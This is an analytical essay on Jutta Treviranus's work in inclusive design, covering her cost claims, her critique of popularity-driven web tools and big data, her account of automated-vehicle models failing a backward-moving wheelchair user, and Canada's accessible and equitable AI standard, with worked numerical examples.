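Whether she is right depends on how long the design lasts. Suppose an ordinary design costs $100,000 to build and $30,000 a year to patch, while hers costs $150,000 and $10,000 a year. Hers becomes cheaper after two and a half years, so it would save money on a government service that runs for a decade but cost more for an app that lasts two years.

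Her published evidence doesn't establish the actual costs. A graph in one of her 2018 articles shows costs rising over time for designs aimed at the centre and falling for designs that include the edge, but it has no figures. Her thesis links to a University of Twente business case on the costs and benefits of implementing Dutch web guidelines, a much narrower subject than her claim. In 2026 she told This is HCD that "economic modeling" and long-term evaluations of services had shown the saving, but she didn't name them. Her evidence in the Sydney case supports the more modest point that building in known requirements costs less than adding them later, but designing with everyone a product might exclude is a much bigger job.

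The tornado also has no final round. Treviranus admits that this won't satisfy anyone who wants to pay for inclusive design only once, but she replies that people and technology keep changing, so a finished design is soon out of date. She is right about that, but budgets are limited. A team that can afford one more round has to decide whom to include next. Because she rejects choosing by the number of people helped, the team has little to go on beyond its own judgment of who is worst off.

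Certification is the hardest problem for Treviranus's approach, which by her own account has no authoritative test of success except the agreement of the people who took part. She told May that once people certify something as accessible or inclusive, they stop criticizing it, and the school exam is an example. But Maguire and Jodhan could point to specific faults in the websites they challenged, and a court would find it much harder to enforce a duty to keep asking who is missing.

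In Ontario, Treviranus led a group reviewing part of the province's accessibility law. Her proposal kept legal requirements but added a "Trusted Authority" to keep looking for people the rules overlooked, and a "Community Hub" where the public could comment on how the rules were working. Treviranus reports that the committees backed it unanimously. Representatives of the AODA Alliance, which campaigns on the law, largely supported it but worried about defining accessibility as relative to each person. Their worry was reasonable, because an organization can dispute a relative standard more easily than a fixed one.

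### Influence and honours

According to OCAD University's profile of Treviranus, the centre's director, large companies such as Microsoft have adopted her method. In the abstract of her thesis, she makes the stronger claim that the framework "formed the basis of the corporate transformation" of such companies. She also writes in the thesis that Microsoft "claimed and expanded" the framework, and she credits two of the company's designers, August de los Reyes and Kat Holmes, with introducing it there.

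Microsoft's published principles resemble hers in calling for designers to recognize exclusion and learn from diversity. But they also include "solve for one, extend to many," which means finding a solution with one excluded person and then spreading it widely. Treviranus is suspicious of spreading any one solution, because the next person may need something else. It is therefore safer to say that she influenced Microsoft's principles than that Microsoft adopted hers. The link is easier to trace at Adobe, because May ran the inclusive design practice there and Treviranus planned to help train its designers.

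Her honours follow the course of her career. She received the Queen Elizabeth II Diamond Jubilee Medal, which Canada gave to some 60,000 people in 2012 for service to the country. She also received the IEC 1906 Award, which the International Electrotechnical Commission, the "IEC" in ISO/IEC 24751, gives to experts for their work on its standards. She won a Women in AI award in 2022 and was named to the Women in AI Ethics list in 2024. The Inclusive Design Research Centre says that both organizations recognized her for her work in AI.

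## From the value of the unpopular to a critique of AI, 2009 to 2026

Treviranus's criticism of AI grew out of an older complaint about the web. In *The value of the unpopular* (2009), she and Stephen Hockema, who was on her project team at the ATRC, argued that websites were discouraging diversity by giving extra prominence to whatever was already popular.

Treviranus's draft of *The Value of the Unpopular* examines the online tools of the time. Tag clouds, which show a site's topics as a group of words, made the busiest topics larger and let the quietest disappear. Forums moved popular discussions to the top, and recommendation systems offered people what others like them had chosen. Each tool increased the popularity it measured. For example, suppose two equally interesting forum topics have 11 and 10 replies, and the forum lists the one with more replies first. If 60 of the next 100 people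 reply to the top topic and 40 to the other, its lead grows from one reply to 21.

She considered the objection that popular views get more attention in any democracy, and granted that the web had let far more people publish. But hits are easy to count and bring in advertising money, so she suspected designers were using popularity where it didn't belong, such as to judge whether an author could be trusted.

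Her project, unpopular.ca, was designing alternatives. One was a "serendipity" button that would recommend something unfamiliar, with a setting for the user's "degree of courage." Another replaced the yes-or-no poll with two opposing statements, and users would say what was wrong with both. The draft reports no trials of these designs. Much of its evidence for the value of diversity concerns groups solving problems, which doesn't show that a tag cloud narrows anyone's thinking. One of the ideas has lasted in We Count, the IDRC's project on AI and data, which offers an inverted word cloud where the rarest answers appear largest.

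In early 2014 Treviranus applied the argument to big data. In *The Value of the Statistically Insignificant*, she objected to governments and schools using large data sets to decide which educational programs to fund. Programs for unusual students would be at a disadvantage, partly because they help few people. Suppose one program raises the marks of 10,000 students by two points each, and another raises those of 30 students by 40 points each. The first has a total effect of 20,000 points and the second only 1,200, although each student in the second gains 20 times as much.

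The second problem is proof, because researchers trust large, representative samples, and nobody can assemble one from people who have little in common. Treviranus's example was assistive technology in special education, where most of the many studies followed only one student or a handful. By the time other researchers had repeated them often enough to be convincing, conditions might have changed. Big data could in principle have pooled rare cases from around the world, but she thought its tools, like earlier research methods, discarded them as "noise."

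She proposed "little data" instead, in which each learner finds out what works for them. This is sensible for anything a person can try repeatedly. A student can read ten passages in one typeface and ten in another and compare the results, which is useful even if the student is unlike anyone else. The approach is much less useful for a decision that someone else makes once, such as whether to admit a student or whether a car should stop.

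### The wheelchair test

In *We Count*, a 2020 talk to a W3C workshop, Treviranus described her "pivotal moment of alarm." She had tested several machine learning models for controlling automated vehicles at intersections. She tried them on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, quickly but erratically. Every model had the vehicle proceed, which would have run the friend over.

The developers told her to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the models made the same choice with greater confidence. They had learned from the new data that people in wheelchairs move forward. Someone crossing backwards faces the curb she came from, so the models would predict that she is moving back toward it, out of the way.

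The details of this story are uncertain. Treviranus dated the test to 2015 in the 2020 talk, but in August 2026 she told This is HCD that it took place in 2013, at the request of "our Ministry of Transportation," and added that other people's retellings are sometimes inaccurate. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), an article about automated vehicles in a transportation magazine, does not mention the test. It describes her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. Well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his chair and push him back to the sidewalk. Treviranus warns only that machines are unlikely to understand Adam better than people do.

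In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability rights organization, Moura (2022) wrote that the system also failed to recognize the friend as a person. Nonprofit Quarterly repeated the claim. Treviranus did not make it in 2020 or 2026, and it fits poorly with her explanation that the retrained models identified a wheelchair user and then predicted the wrong movement.

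No published protocol for the test appears to exist. In her accounts, Treviranus doesn't name the models, say how many there were or explain how she measured their confidence. The omission from the 2017 article is odd, but the article was only two pages long, and she may have had reasons to keep the developers' results private. The test probably happened in some form, since she has described the sequence of events consistently, but nobody else can check it.

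Moura calls the story "anecdotal evidence." Treviranus dislikes the word "anecdotal" because she thinks risk assessors use it to dismiss any harm that affects only a few people. She has a point about the first half of the story, because one failure is enough to show that failure is possible. But to confirm the second half, that extra data made the models more confident, a reader would need to see the scores from before and after, and what the developers had added.

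### What more data can do

The effect she describes is at least easy to produce. Here is an invented example, much simpler than any real vehicle. A model watches video clips of wheelchair users and estimates the chance that the next one will move forward as

(forward clips + 1) / (all clips + 2)

The added numbers keep the model's estimate from reaching 100 percent after a few clips. If all of the first 50 clips show forward movement, the estimated probability that the next one will too is 51/52, or 98.1 percent. The developers then collect 5,000 clips, five of which show someone moving backwards. The estimate rises to 4,996/5,002, or 99.9 percent, so the model now rates backward movement as less likely than it did before the data included any examples of it.

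If one wheelchair user in a thousand moves backwards, the model's answer of 99.9 percent is right for wheelchair users as a group, but it doesn't help the person who always moves backwards.

An engineer could object that a car doesn't need to predict a person's movement from how other people move, because it can track that person directly. Suppose someone is 4 metres from the car's path, and half a second later is 3.25 metres from it. At that speed they will reach the path in a little over two seconds, whichever way their chair is facing. Automated vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Moura notes that not all sensors rely on learned algorithms. An erratic path is harder to predict, but the car could slow down in response.

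The developers could also show the model the rare clips more often. If each of the five backward clips appeared 1,000 times, the estimate of forward movement would fall to about 50 percent. Or they could leave the estimate alone and count some errors as worse than others. An estimate of 99.9 percent still leaves about one chance in 834 that the person is moving backwards. If going ahead would cause a collision in that case, the car should wait, because a collision is obviously more than 834 times as bad as a needless stop.

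Treviranus told This is HCD that some developers had "oversampled" data about wheelchair users. She didn't say that this data showed anyone moving backwards, and extra clips of forward movement would have made the problem worse. Her story therefore doesn't show that these remedies fail.

Her broader reply is that nobody can list all the rare cases in advance. A developer who has heard about her friend can add clips of backward movement, but the next person may do something else the developer has never seen. She also argues that disabled people form no cluster in the data for a model to find, because they share only their distance from the average, as in her human starburst.

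This is a good answer to anyone who proposes fixing the problem one category at a time. It is a weaker answer to tracking, which doesn't depend on categories, and to a rule that makes a car drive cautiously whenever its model has low confidence. That rule can fail because a model can be wrong with high confidence, as in her story, but engineers can measure and work on that problem. A car that relies on statistics doesn't have to treat everyone as average.

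There is little recent independent evidence on how vehicles treat people like her friend. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people looking at scenarios involving autonomous vehicles. Participants consistently paid less visual attention to people with reduced mobility than to other demographic groups, even though they broadly endorsed fairness and diversity. A laboratory experiment with data science experts supported the findings. The study helps explain how designers might overlook wheelchair users, but it tested people rather than vehicle sensors, which may fail in different ways or not at all.

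Ibrahimi and colleagues cite *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) for the claim that vehicles themselves often struggle to recognize wheelchair users. That report grew out of a workshop and thanks Treviranus for her "generous edits and suggestions," so it isn't fully independent of her. It is also old by the standards of the technology.

Treviranus said in 2026 that automated vehicles had "progressed a bit" but still hadn't solved the problem she found. She cited no new test. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Disabled pedestrians may well share in this large benefit, but we can't tell from an average whether they do. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes, two of them with people who move in very unusual ways, and the driverless cars had 200, including six with such people.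 Injury crashes would have fallen 80 percent overall but tripled for this small group.

### Three sources of discrimination

In the 2020 talk, Treviranus distinguished three ways AI can discriminate. The first is missing data. Some people leave few digital traces because they can't use digital services, and developers may delete the records of others as noise. The second is a biased algorithm, which can pick up human prejudice from how people label and interpret its training data. The third, which she considers the most fundamental, is statistical reasoning itself. A conclusion drawn from a whole population is accurate for people near the middle, less accurate further out, and wrong at the edge.

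Better data can help with the first two. She argues that it can't fix the third, because even if a data set includes disabled people in exact proportion to their numbers, each kind of unusual person is still rare. The usual tests for bias don't catch this either, because they compare how a system treats a defined group, such as women, with how it treats everyone else. Disabled people vary too much to form one such group, and many won't identify themselves because of the stigma.

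Her description of the third source is too sweeping. A prediction about an unusual person can be right, because someone who is unusual in one respect may be ordinary in the respect that matters. How someone crosses a road, for example, has no bearing on whether they will repay a loan. It is more defensible to say that a model has fewer comparable cases to learn from when a person is more unusual, so its errors are more likely and harder to detect.

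She also criticizes the European Union's AI Act for concentrating on high-impact systems, because misjudgments by many minor systems can add up to serious harm for one person. For example, someone who faces 20 minor automated decisions a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, can expect one error every two and a half years. If the chance is 20 percent, they can expect four errors a year.

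### Mowing the bell curve

One of the IDRC's experiments, the "lawnmower of justice," cuts the top off the bell curve by removing some of the data from the crowded middle, so that data at the edges has more influence on the model. In the invented example, developers might keep only 50 of the 4,995 forward clips and all five backward ones. The estimate of forward movement would then drop from 99.9 to 89.5 percent.

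This closely resembles undersampling, a standard technique in machine learning, and has much the same effect as giving rare errors more weight. So her own remedy suggests that changing the data can help, provided the change doesn't just add more of everything in proportion. Like those methods, it adds no new examples, so there are still only five backward clips, and a model trained on less data from the middle may do worse there.

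Treviranus called the lawnmower "a very early model." She told the workshop that systems that value the edge adapt better to change and cope better with the unexpected, but she gave no measurements. A contest she had announced in 2017 was a more promising source of evidence. In this "race to the edge," universities and colleges would set secret tests of unusual cases for machine learning developers, starting that October, and publish the results. It could show whether a system handles cases its developers didn't prepare for, which is central to her argument.

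Her other remedy is for hiring software, which commonly learns what a company's successful employees have in common and looks for more people like them. Treviranus warns that this produces "clones" and leaves the company badly prepared for change. She would have the software look for skills the company lacks. If a company has 30 programmers and nobody who has ever used a screen reader, an applicant who uses one every day would move up the list.

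The idea is attractive because it doesn't require applicants to disclose a disability or fit a category, much as AccessForAll described needs without a diagnosis. But the software would still have to distinguish useful rare skills from irrelevant ones, and someone would have to specify how. Treviranus told This is HCD that her team had been looking at the approach, but she gave no results.

### Help that makes people more alike

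Treviranus isn't against AI itself, and in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024) she called it "life changing" when it turns visual information, speech, sound or movement into a form that a person can use. At the start of her career she had seen the computer as a "translation device," and AI makes it a much better one.

She worries that AI is best at helping people come closer to average. She understands why a teenager with a learning difference who wants to fit in would use a chatbot to write like everyone else, but classmates and teachers may then become less tolerant of unpolished writing. She told This is HCD that people who speak through a communication device can lose their quirks of expression when AI supplies the words.

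She calls the overall tendency "digital eugenics," a phrase that is hard to justify. Eugenics was a deliberate program to control who could have children, and the people it targeted had little say. Much of what she describes comes from people choosing a tool because it helps them, and she offers no measure of how much individuality they lose. Her concern about the communication device is more persuasive, because a person who relies on it for every conversation can't easily switch to another voice.

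### A national standard

Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025). OCAD University gives its release date as December 3, 2025. Accessibility Standards Canada's announcement is headlined *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, but its text describes the standard only as the first National Standard of Canada on accessible AI.

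The standard is voluntary. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, writes standards for federally regulated organizations but can't enforce them. It can recommend them to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and Treviranus said in August 2026 that this one was "potentially moving to regulation." For now, the standard's "shall" clauses bind only organizations that want to claim they comply.

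Her third source of discrimination appears among the definitions as "statistical discrimination," along with the statement that proportional data can't fix it. The main requirements include these:

- Disabled people must be able to take part in every stage of an AI system's life, from creating data sets to monitoring the results, and to use the finished system.
- Organizations must report how well a system performs for disabled people separately from its overall performance.
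- They must consider small harms that add up, and they can't use a lack of precise figures as a reason to delay preventing serious harm.
- They must keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers.
- They must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a human with relevant expertise.
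- They must stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria until they fix it or end it.

The standard gives practical examples. A deaf person must be able to refuse an AI sign language interpreter and get a human one. A blind student must be able to refuse exam software that watches eye movements. Another example is a set of face images, more than 90 percent of them from people without disabilities. An organization could use it to help check passports if staff can step in without delay, but not to control a door when there is no other way to get in.

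Some of the standard's requirements don't fit well with Treviranus's arguments. Separate results for disabled people are still averages, so if a system works for 95 out of 100 disabled users, the report will look good even if the system fails the same five people every time. The standard also requires organizations to make it impossible to identify anyone from their data, although she says that removing names doesn't protect people whose needs are highly unusual. The registry fits her concerns better because it can record a harm that happened to only one person.

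The standard can also be a basis for certification, which she distrusts. She told This is HCD that a growing industry checks AI systems for compliance and gives "false assurance" about harms to outliers. According to its introduction, the standard emphasizes processes and outcomes because precise technical rules couldn't cover such varied people or keep up with AI. That is reasonable, but it leaves much to the auditor's judgment, as ATAG did.

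Consent and a human alternative make sense for a job application or an exam, but they would not have protected her friend at the intersection. A pedestrian can't consent to the decisions of every approaching car or ask for a human driver. Moura makes a similar point about the right to contest a decision, which is of little use when a car has to act at once. The parts of the standard on testing, monitoring and stopping a system that fails are more relevant to automated vehicles.
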